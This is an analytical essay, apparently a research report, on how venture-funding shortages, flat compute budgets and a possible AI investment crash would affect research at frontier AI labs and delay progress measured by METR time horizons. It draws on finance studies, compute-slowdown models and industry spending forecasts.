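Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Financial Distancing*, studied how venture investment and innovation change in downturns. In the first two months of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States, early-stage venture investment fell by 38 per cent, while late-stage investment changed little. During recessions between 1976 and 2017, patents from venture-backed firms became less original and less closely related to basic science, and other inventors cited them less. These declines were larger at start-ups backed by early-stage funds.

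The comparison with other American patents from the same period controls for anything that made all inventors less productive. It doesn't rule out that recessions hurt venture-backed firms through weaker customer demand as well as scarcer money. The 2020 slump also ended quickly, and venture investment reached a record the following year, so a sharp fall in funding may not last long enough to change much research.

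These results suggest that a funding shortage would hurt AI newcomers with unfamiliar methods before it hurt the leading labs. OpenAI's experience in late 2026 is a partial exception, because a company that needs tens of billions of dollars can run out of willing investors while small start-ups still find them easily.

### Extra cash and unusual drugs

Large, profitable companies also seem to take more risks when they have more cash. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured a drug candidate's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of earlier drugs. Novel candidates were less likely to win approval from American regulators but were based on more valuable patents.

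The economists then used Medicare Part D, which began paying for older Americans' prescription drugs in 2006. It brought a windfall mainly to companies whose existing drugs served many older patients and would stay protected from cheap copies for years. Two companies with similar patients could therefore receive very different amounts of extra cash. The companies that gained more went on to develop more novel drugs, but not more drugs that closely resembled existing ones.

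The main doubt is whether cash was the cause, because Part D also made future drugs for older people more profitable. Comparing companies by how long their existing drugs would stay protected helps address this, since a new drug would have benefited from the programme whichever company developed it. It is harder to rule out that companies with newer drugs were better at research.

This study is perhaps the most relevant to AGI. Drug companies had money and weren't close to bankruptcy, yet they held back from risky projects until they had more. An AI lab with less cash than it planned for might likewise keep improving its current models, which is like developing drugs that copy an existing success, and postpone research that will probably fail but would matter greatly if it worked. The parallel is not exact, because no drug company has promised its investors and staff anything as ambitious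 as AGI.

### Research after a stock-market listing

Listing on the stock market brings in money but also new owners. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared two groups of innovative American firms that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003: nearly 1,500 that completed the listing and about 300 that withdrew.

Simply comparing firms that withdrew with those that didn't would be misleading, because weak firms may withdraw more often. Bernstein therefore used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each firm filed. A fall in the index makes a firm more likely to withdraw, but two months of share prices shouldn't otherwise affect the quality of its research years later.

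Firms that went public produced about as many patents as before, but the quality of their own patents, measured by citations, fell by about 40 per cent relative to firms that stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The firms made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology. The decline was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that protection from shareholders helps.

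Acharya and Xu (2017), by contrast, found that in industries that depend heavily on outside finance, listed firms had more patents, and better and more novel ones, than similar private firms. Bernstein studied a different question, following firms through the listing itself, while Acharya and Xu compared public and private firms more generally. Frontier AI depends on outside finance more than almost any other industry, so listing may help labs more than Bernstein's average suggests.

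Anthropic's founders also have far more protection from shareholders than a chief executive gets from chairing the board. Losing inventors may be a more serious risk than shareholder pressure. In November 2026, many of Anthropic's early employees became rich enough to leave, and its special voting share doesn't prevent them from doing so.

### Which prediction fits which lab

The theories conflict most over a lab whose results have disappointed its investors. Escalation suggests that its founders would spend more on the same plan, performance feedback suggests that the lab would search for new plans, and threat rigidity suggests that it would search less. George and colleagues (2006) face a similar problem in explaining how organisations respond to threats to their legitimacy. They combine threat rigidity with prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when they expect to lose,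 so they have to specify when each applies.

How an AI lab responds to a funding shortage seems to depend in most cases on whether its founders control it, how close it is to insolvency, and where its next funding comes from. The table combines the first two conditions.

| | Founders in control | Investors or a parent in control |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of cash | Continues frontier training through several disappointing models, while looking for more revenue | Moves towards products it can sell sooner if results disappoint |
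| Close to insolvency | Wants to continue, but has to accept a lender's or buyer's terms | Protects revenue and sells the research team or the whole lab |

These predictions are inferences from studies of other kinds of firm, and nobody has tested them on AI labs. How close a lab is to insolvency probably matters most, because founders' beliefs have little effect once somebody else decides what they may spend. If the lab has enough cash, founder control makes escalation more likely, but it also makes it easier to change direction if the founders change their minds.

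Where a lab's next funding comes from can matter more than who controls the lab or how much cash it has. Anthropic's founders have both control and cash, but the company relies increasingly on customers, which gives them a strong reason to favour models that customers want. OpenAI still needs investors, so it may find ambitious research easier to defend than its losses suggest, as long as those investors still believe in AGI. Google DeepMind depends on the patience of Google's executives.

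### From thousands of firms to a handful of labs

The average effect in a study of 1,347 firms may not predict what two or three labs would do. Some firms in the sample cut research deeply while others increased it, and the average doesn't indicate which OpenAI would do. With so few labs, the beliefs of five or six people could easily matter more than the effects that economists measure.

The labs are also far larger than the firms in these studies. American companies together spent less than $200 billion of their own money on research in 2000. OpenAI's forecasts imply total spending of about $145 billion in 2027, although much of that is for serving customers and the dollar has lost value since 2000. OpenAI's fundraising is large enough to affect what other companies can raise, whereas an ordinary firm can seek another $50 million from a new investor without affecting the market.

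OpenAI and Anthropic have suppliers that are also large investors in them, which few high-technology firms had in the 1990s. This should make the labs' research less sensitive to the mood of ordinary investors than those firms' research was, though the labs' compute commitments may have the opposite effect.

Economists also count patents, which are public and easy to compare. AI labs keep many of their best methods secret and release others in papers, so a study of their patents would miss much of their research. None of the finance studies record whether a firm gave up its founding aim. If one lab cut its research spending by a fifth but kept trying to build AGI, and another kept its budget but spent it all on chatbots, this kind of data would show a cut only at the lab still pursuing AGI.

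## How much a fall in compute spending would delay progress

The finance studies estimate how much research spending falls when money is short, but not how much this delays the results. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a rough way to estimate the delay for AI. In the paper's model, if a lab's R&D compute grows half as fast, its AI systems also improve half as fast.

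### Measuring progress in human working time

Whitfill and his co-authors measure progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model succeeds half the time on programming tasks that take an expert two hours, its 50 per cent horizon is two hours. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter, because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

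Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues at METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. The best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that they were estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that took experts that long. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

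The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

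A lab could also reach a one-month horizon and still be some way from AGI. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He concluded that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the trend suggests, and that the gap is growing.

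### How the model works

Whitfill and colleagues start with the compute a lab uses to train a model and how efficiently it uses it:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result, A doubles. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares such a gain to owning a larger fleet of chips. F is whatever function turns "effective compute", which combines C and A, into a time horizon.

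Algorithmic efficiency improves because labs run experiments:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly more experiments speed up discovery, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experiments grow at a steady rate for long enough, these two forces settle into a balance:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Finally, suppose that 1 per cent more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by γ per cent, and that training and experiments grow at the same rate. Then:

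growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

The terms in front of "growth of R&D compute" are all constants, so halving that growth halves the other side of the equation. Growth is measured on a log scale, so a lab whose compute quadruples every year would halve its growth if its compute only doubled each year.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI, which makes the constant about 0.89. If a lab's R&D compute quadruples every year, its horizon should grow by a factor of 4^0.89, or about 3.4, each year. That means it doubles roughly every seven months, close to the trend Kwa and colleagues found. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon should double about every 14 months.

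The most doubtful assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on experiments, so the equations leave out researchers, both human and AI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself very quickly without more hardware. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of only 1.6 a year, much more slowly than its compute. A lab short of money would probably slow its hiring too, which would bring the figure back towards 50.

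### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant and training methods stay the same, every tenfold increase in training compute should multiply the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since each family includes models of several sizes trained in much the same way. They plotted horizon against compute on logarithmic scales and fitted lines with a shared slope to 30 data points.

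The shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation within each family and benchmark. The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which isn't the best use of a large model's compute. Adjusting for this raised the variation explained to 94.9 per cent. With γ at 0.454, ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

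This test is fairly weak. Whitfill and colleagues mostly inferred horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them, and they covered only two families of models. They also tested only the link from training compute to horizon, not the claim that experiments drive algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

### A delay without a shortage

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effect of slower compute growth using OpenAI's spending plan, as The Information reported it in September 2025. Under that plan, compute would grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They projected that models would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute growth stayed on trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. A one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability would be delayed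 by only about two years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the work towards them happens at the slower pace. If the pace of progress halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late.

The four-year delay follows from an OpenAI forecast that didn't assume a shortage. Most companies would have thought the planned spending very ambitious, but progress still slows because nobody can keep multiplying a budget that large at the old rate. The delay would be longer if ever larger training runs bring diminishing returns, and there are hints of this in the largest Llama and Qwen models. In a version of the estimate that allows for this, even the one-week milestone arrives seven years late.

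### From two working days to a working month

Suppose a lab's best model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, and the lab wants to reach one working month, or 167 hours:

167 ÷ 16 = 10.4, or 3.4 doublings

3.4 doublings × 4 months = about 13.5 months

3.4 doublings × 8 months = about 27 months

If horizons double every four months, the lab reaches the target horizon in 13.5 months. If its compute growth halves and its horizon growth halves too, each doubling takes eight months, so the lab reaches the target in 27 months, a delay of 13.5 months. If horizon growth falls by 45 per cent instead, the delay is about 11 months.

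The four-month doubling time is more recent than the model. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* calculated from the update that horizons had recently been doubling about every three and a half months. Newsroom America reports a four-month doubling time for METR's chart before its November update. Faster doubling shortens the delay in calendar time. At seven months per doubling, halving compute growth would delay this lab by about two years.

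OpenAI's plan has also changed. A 2025 headline in The Information gave its computing cost as $350 billion, and by July 2026 OpenAI was forecasting $856 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same years. If OpenAI can pay for the larger plan, its compute growth will slow later than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, and the one-month milestone will probably come before 2033.

The recent speed-up is hard to reconcile with the model. If compute growth had caused it, a lab whose compute used to quadruple every year would have had to start increasing it elevenfold. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in November 2026 that compute spending was increasing only fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Something other than faster compute growth must have helped, such as better training methods or AI's own contribution to research.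 It is unclear whether that help would continue through a funding crunch. If it did, the 27-month estimate could be too pessimistic.

### Flat spending still buys more compute

A lab with a flat budget can still increase its compute, because newer chips do more work for the same money. If each dollar buys 40 per cent more computing every year, a lab that rents its chips at current market prices can use 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before without spending more.

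A lab that buys its own chips gets a larger boost in computing power at first. If it spends $10 billion on chips every year, its older chips keep running alongside the new ones, and the total grows until the lab has to retire old chips as fast as it adds new ones. Long leases at fixed prices reduce the boost, because the lab keeps paying the original price for aging chips.

Growth of 40 per cent a year is still only about a quarter as fast, in logarithmic terms, as quadrupling. Applied to the same example, the model gives:

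| Yearly growth in R&D compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 16 hours to 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Four times | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Two times | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.4 times, on a flat budget | 16.5 months | 56 months |

A frozen budget would therefore delay the lab by about three and a half years. That is surprisingly long for a company that hasn't cut anything, and it shows how much recent progress has depended on budgets that rise every year. A lab could shorten the delay by moving chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue when it most needed it.

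### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Labs could make up for scarce compute if algorithms kept improving quickly despite the shortage. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ enormously, partly because researchers measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to use experiments to reconstruct the historical gains. Anson Ho reviewed the other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

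| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Main stage of training, 2012–2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 times | Running open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
| Whitfill and colleagues | About 3.5 times | Training, inferred from time horizons |
| Bengio and colleagues | 2 to 6 times | Compute needed for equal performance |
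| Epoch AI | About 10 times, plausibly 2 to 50 | All training, a best guess |
| MIRI | About 60 times | Catching up with levels already reached |

The highest figure is the least relevant to a frontier lab. Labs that are behind can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation, but the lab with the best model has no better one to copy. In an early case that Ho describes, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

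Gundlach and colleagues make the strongest case that algorithmic gains depend on scale. They trained small language models using the LSTM, a standard design before 2017, and the Transformer, the design that underlies today's models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 raises the advantage of switching to an early Transformer to 352 times.

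In total, the researchers account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The other changes they tested, such as new optimisers, together made less than a tenfold difference. If they are right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from two old ones, whose benefits grew as labs trained larger models. Those benefits would stop growing if training runs did. Labs short of compute might also miss the next such idea, because it could look unimpressive in a small test.

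Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

T is training compute. If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab can afford larger training runs.

Ho, writing in February 2026, finds the evidence suggestive but shaky. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments so small that they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude, and they didn't study the later stages of training. Ho also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have favoured methods that work well at large scale because they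 expected ever more compute. Researchers who expected a shortage would have reason to look for different methods.

Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale matters less for a mild slowdown than for a lab that stops enlarging its training runs and relies on algorithmic improvements instead. In the Whitfill model, algorithmic progress already slows in line with experiments, so halving compute growth halves progress in either case. A lab that stops enlarging its training runs would fall behind gradually if the gains don't depend on scale, but would soon stop improving altogether if they depend on it entirely.

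### AI that does its own research

A lab could also replace some of the missing money with work by its own models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would be enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per point on the index × points gained from better algorithms

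If the result is above 1, progress speeds up by itself. They put the first number at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds around 15 points. For progress to speed up by itself, each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

Their rough estimate for recent years is 9 per cent, which gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. The 9 per cent comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive, with that increase spread over a 16-point gain on the index. People tend to overestimate such effects, so the true average is probably lower. But the effect has been growing, so each point gained by the latest models may add more to productivity than the average suggests.

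As long as the result stays below 1, a lab with a fixed stock of chips and staff would progress more slowly each year and would still need investors. If the result is above 1, the lab could in principle speed up using the chips it already had, and it would need money mainly to keep them running.

METR's review of Anthropic in November 2026 found progress about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which offers some support for a weaker link between money and progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure very uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

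But Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year. METR observed AI helping research while the supply of chips was growing rapidly, so it did not observe AI making up for a lack of chips. It saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful part for judging the effect of a shortage.

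In the version of the Whitfill model that includes researchers, AI labour could offset part of the slowdown. If AI makes a lab's effective research staff grow fourfold a year, as fast as its compute, and staff growth stays at that rate when compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about a third instead of a half. The lab in the earlier example then needs about 20 months instead of 27.

Automated researchers also need chips, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools rose 100-fold in six months. More efficient models would help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that gets more research done per chip from AI that can do a larger share of the research. If the cost of running a given model falls to a third each year, as *The Price of Progress* suggests, a lab with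 a fixed number of chips could run three times as many automated researchers of the same quality after a year. They would still have to share the remaining chips for their experiments, and a shortage would probably hurt those experiments most.

### Construction takes time too

Compute growth might slow even if investors stayed generous. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 piece for Epoch AI that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. A lab could rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. A $3 billion data centre usually takes one to two years to build, and spending $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

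Investors usually commit such sums in stages, waiting to see whether one stage pays off before funding the next, so longer construction means longer waits between decisions. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute at the time. If that had kept growing 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030. Edelman and Ho expected the longer waits to delay this to around 2035.

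They acknowledge that the effect could be half as large, and that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. So far the labs' spending shows no sign of the slowdown. But Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold. A lab can expand faster than the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

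A funding shortage would delay progress less if construction were going to limit growth anyway. For example, if the pace of building power stations and chip factories allows a lab's compute only to double each year, a shortage of money that would also limit it to doubling would cause no further delay.

Because data centres take a long time to build, much of the delay would also come later. Data centres that labs ordered in 2025 will open even if investors are nervous in 2027, provided somebody pays the remaining bills. A lab that couldn't order new capacity for six months might notice little at first, but two years later it would lack the data centre it had been unable to order. Even if its funding recovered in the meantime, it couldn't fill the gap quickly.

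### Slower growth, fewer chips and new tenants

A "fall in compute" can mean that a lab's compute grows more slowly, that it shrinks, or that another company takes it over. The Whitfill model is designed for the first case.

A lab whose compute quadruples every year doubles it every six months. If it loses half of its chips once and then resumes its old growth rate, it ends up roughly six months behind schedule. If its compute keeps shrinking, the formula no longer applies, because it implies that algorithms would get worse. Researchers would still remember what they had learned, and the lab would keep the models it had already trained. Experiments would still lead to improvements, but more slowly.

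Managers can also choose what to cut first. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. With the same split, a lab that lost half of its 100 units of R&D compute could keep all 10 units for its next big training run and cut experiments from 90 units to 40. The next model would arrive on time, so outsiders could easily conclude that the shortage had done no harm, but later models would suffer from the lack of new ideas.

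When compute passes from one lab to another, the lab that loses it may suffer badly while the field hardly slows. Anthropic now rents chips that xAI had built up for its own models, and they are presumably no less useful for research at Anthropic. If a lab took over the chips of an equally large rival and used them the same way, its R&D compute would double, equal to about six months of growth at the old rate. Progress at the frontier could then come slightly sooner than if both labs had survived, though one fewer lab would be trying its own ideas. If the lab used the added chips to serve customers instead, less research would be done overall, even though the total number of chips hadn't changed.

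## Arguments about an industry-wide crash and who would keep paying

When one lab runs short of money, its rivals can rent its chips and hire its researchers, so overall AI progress may hardly slow. But if investors pulled back from the whole industry, most rivals would be short of money too. Commentators disagree about how much this would delay AGI, and much depends on whether someone else would fund the labs.

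### Would a crash cause a long delay?

In *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (October 2025), Mowshowitz wrote that a financial crisis in AI would have at most modest effects on when developers build AI capable enough to threaten humanity's survival.

The opposite view is that a crash could slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. A reader argued this in reply to Benjamin Todd's essay *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), which warned that AI shares might well halve in value. The reader argued that AI improves because compute and algorithms improve exponentially, which depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A crash would interrupt both. The reader thought a crash would have done less harm to the iPhone, because Apple had more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to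 invest it. The bet on compute that the second *International AI Safety Report* describes gives this argument some support.

Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot. But he said share prices can crash without investment falling much, especially since the big cloud companies' revenues don't rise and fall much with the economy. He added that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so new advances might attract more money before any cuts took effect. The reader hadn't considered this and now thought it less likely that falling investment and slower progress would keep making each other worse.

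Much of the disagreement depends on how long the crash would last. In the delay model described earlier, a lab whose compute normally quadruples every year makes about a quarter of its usual progress on a flat budget. It would be about nine months behind after one flat year and almost four years behind after five. Mowshowitz could therefore be right about a short crash and the reader about a long one.

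### Falling share prices and falling investment

Nvidia's shares fell 60 per cent in 2022, by Todd's figures, yet OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and released ChatGPT in November. Labs needed far less money then, so this is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a crash today.

In the autumn of 2026 shares again fell while investment was rising. Alphabet's shares lost 12.6 per cent in one day after its results in late October, and Meta's lost almost a fifth of their value in a month, according to a German stock-market site's *Alphabet Aktie, Amazon Aktie, Microsoft Aktie* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. That quarter ended before the worst of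 the share falls, so the companies may still cut spending in response.

Todd has since become less confident that investment would hold up. He notes that much more of it now seems to depend on debt, and that the big cloud companies spend far more relative to their revenue than they did when he wrote his essay.

Most forecasters expect investment to keep growing, but more slowly. Colliander (2026), in *Investeringarna bakom AI mattas av i det tysta*, reports that the bank UBS expected capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to rise 76 per cent to $673 billion in 2026, then 25 per cent in 2027 and 6 per cent in 2028. The credit rating agency Moody's is more optimistic about the near future. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports that Moody's expects the five companies above and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, to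 spend over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Fund managers are more pessimistic. In Bank of America's November survey, cited by PYMNTS, 52 per cent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. A cut by one company would be enough to prove them right, even if the industry's total spending kept growing.

Even the slower spending growth that UBS forecasts would matter. Suppose a lab's research budget grew at the forecast rates, and each dollar bought 40 per cent more computing every year. The lab's compute would grow about 2.5-fold in 2026 but only 1.5-fold in 2028. In the delay model, progress in 2028 would then be less than half as fast as in 2026, even though spending would be at a record high.

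### Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

If investors grew nervous, the big technology companies would be the most obvious replacement source of funding, but they have less spare cash than they used to. In the latest quarter, the five companies PYMNTS counted together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated. Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle drew on reserves or raised money. PYMNTS notes that this doesn't by itself mean they are under financial strain.

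Amazon's results show both the attraction and the cost of investing in AI. Its cloud revenue grew by 39 per cent in the third quarter to $46 billion, the fastest growth in almost five years, but its total profit fell 2.4 per cent to about $20.7 billion. Alphabet's cloud business is also growing fast, but growth in its advertising and search businesses weakened and its free cash flow turned negative.

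Moody's thinks most of the five hyperscalers could still take on more debt, although together they already had about $770 billion by mid-2026. They had made another $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly don't count as debt, including about $1 trillion in data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Moody's warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at the financially weaker companies. JPMorgan Private Bank expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach its lowest point in 2027 and turn positive in 2028, according to an optimistic opinion column by Peters (2026), *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*.

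These companies could keep one lab running for a small fraction of what they already spend. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, which is what the five companies spent on property and equipment in about 16 days. Cutting their own construction by a tenth would free enough money to cover it.

The large technology companies might not want to fund outside labs through a crash. Alphabet and Meta have labs of their own and would probably fund those first. Microsoft has its own superintelligence team and can use OpenAI's models through 2032 whether or not OpenAI keeps training new ones. Amazon has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and might prefer to support the stronger of the two.

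The hyperscalers can also do well without AGI. Peters argues that they can charge cloud customers more when computing is scarce and run their own applications more cheaply when it is plentiful. If she is right, they have less reason than OpenAI to gamble on AGI in a bad year. Their shareholders would also object, since only 16 per cent of the fund managers in the Bank of America survey wanted companies to increase capital spending. Zuckerberg could ignore them because he controls most of Meta's votes. Microsoft's and Amazon's executives would find that harder, and might instead hire start-ups' researchers without taking on the start-ups' costs, as they did in 2024.

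### Governments and armed forces

The Computer Weekly opinion piece *What happens if Silicon Valley’s AI investment bubble bursts?* argues that technology leaders would look for other sources of funding for AGI, such as the US government and the Gulf monarchies' sovereign wealth funds. The Chatham House opinion piece *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American AI companies would turn from consumer products to defence and national security contracts.

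Frontier labs have already begun to sell to the military. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth at most $200 million. OpenAI burned more than that every two days in 2026. A large government could afford to fund a frontier lab, but it would have to treat AGI as a national project rather than just more software to buy.

Armed forces would probably want something narrower than AGI, as DARPA did in the 1970s. Chatham House mentions autonomous weapons and tools for analysing intelligence, which a lab could supply using its existing models or specialised versions of them. But a government that feared a rival country would reach AGI first might pay for frontier training even if it had no immediate use for the results.

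The midterm elections also made new obstacles to data centres more likely, so a lab could win a defence contract and still struggle to get enough computing capacity for its next model.

Gulf funds might be a better match for AGI research. Computer Weekly describes OpenAI as central to the Gulf monarchies' plans to become technology hubs, so the monarchies might ask for data centres on their own territory in return for their money. A lab could accept that without changing its research. But the article exaggerates in calling these funds bottomless, since the $278 billion that OpenAI expects to need by 2030 would take up more than a quarter of even a $1 trillion fund.

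### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Chatham House thinks China would cope better with a crash because its AI sector draws on state investment, subsidies and private capital. It also argues Chinese developers concentrate on gradual improvements and practical uses, often with small, cheap models that anyone can download. If American companies raised their prices or retreated to government work, Chinese companies could win customers in developing countries.

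This would help Chinese companies commercially without necessarily bringing AGI closer. DeepSeek may be an exception, given its founder's aims. Chatham House also assumed in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding a year later that progress had sped up.

Chinese labs would probably run short of advanced chips before they ran short of money. In November 2026 the United States began requiring its permission for shipments of advanced chips to four South-east Asian countries. It also said it would clamp down on data centres that let Chinese companies use restricted chips remotely, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). More money from Beijing would not quickly solve the chip shortage. If American funding collapsed, Chinese labs might catch up with the frontier,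 but they would find it harder to advance it as fast as before.

### Customers

Customers already pay for much of Anthropic's research. But growth in customers' spending on AI slowed sharply while usage soared, according to the Greek Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. Labs charge businesses by the token, a unit of text often a little shorter than a word. Token prices fell in 2026 as customers got access to cheaper open models and OpenAI and Anthropic fought a price war.

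If the price of a token halves, customers have to use twice as many for a lab to earn the same revenue. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that TechCrunch found that usage had not grown enough to make up for lower prices and that overall spending on AI had stalled.

PYMNTS's survey of customers is more encouraging. Of the 180 senior technology executives surveyed between May and July 2026, all at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, none intended to cut their AI budget and 73 per cent expected to raise it. But the survey came before the autumn slump, and a company can raise its budget and still spend more slowly than the labs had hoped.

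The companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest, according to Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp. He told Axios that businesses can now get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model. This is a problem for a lab pursuing AGI, which needs customers to pay extra for its best model to help fund the next one. Customers will probably keep paying extra where a better model saves them a lot of work, as in programming. They are unlikely to pay for research whose results they can't use for years.

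### Cheap chips after a crash

A crash would also lower the labs' costs. A company that has borrowed money to buy chips will usually rent them out for any price above the cost of running them, because idle chips earn nothing. Something similar happened after 2000, because telecoms companies had laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5 per cent of the reorganised business for $250 million. Other companies could then build internet services on cheap capacity that earlier investors had paid for.

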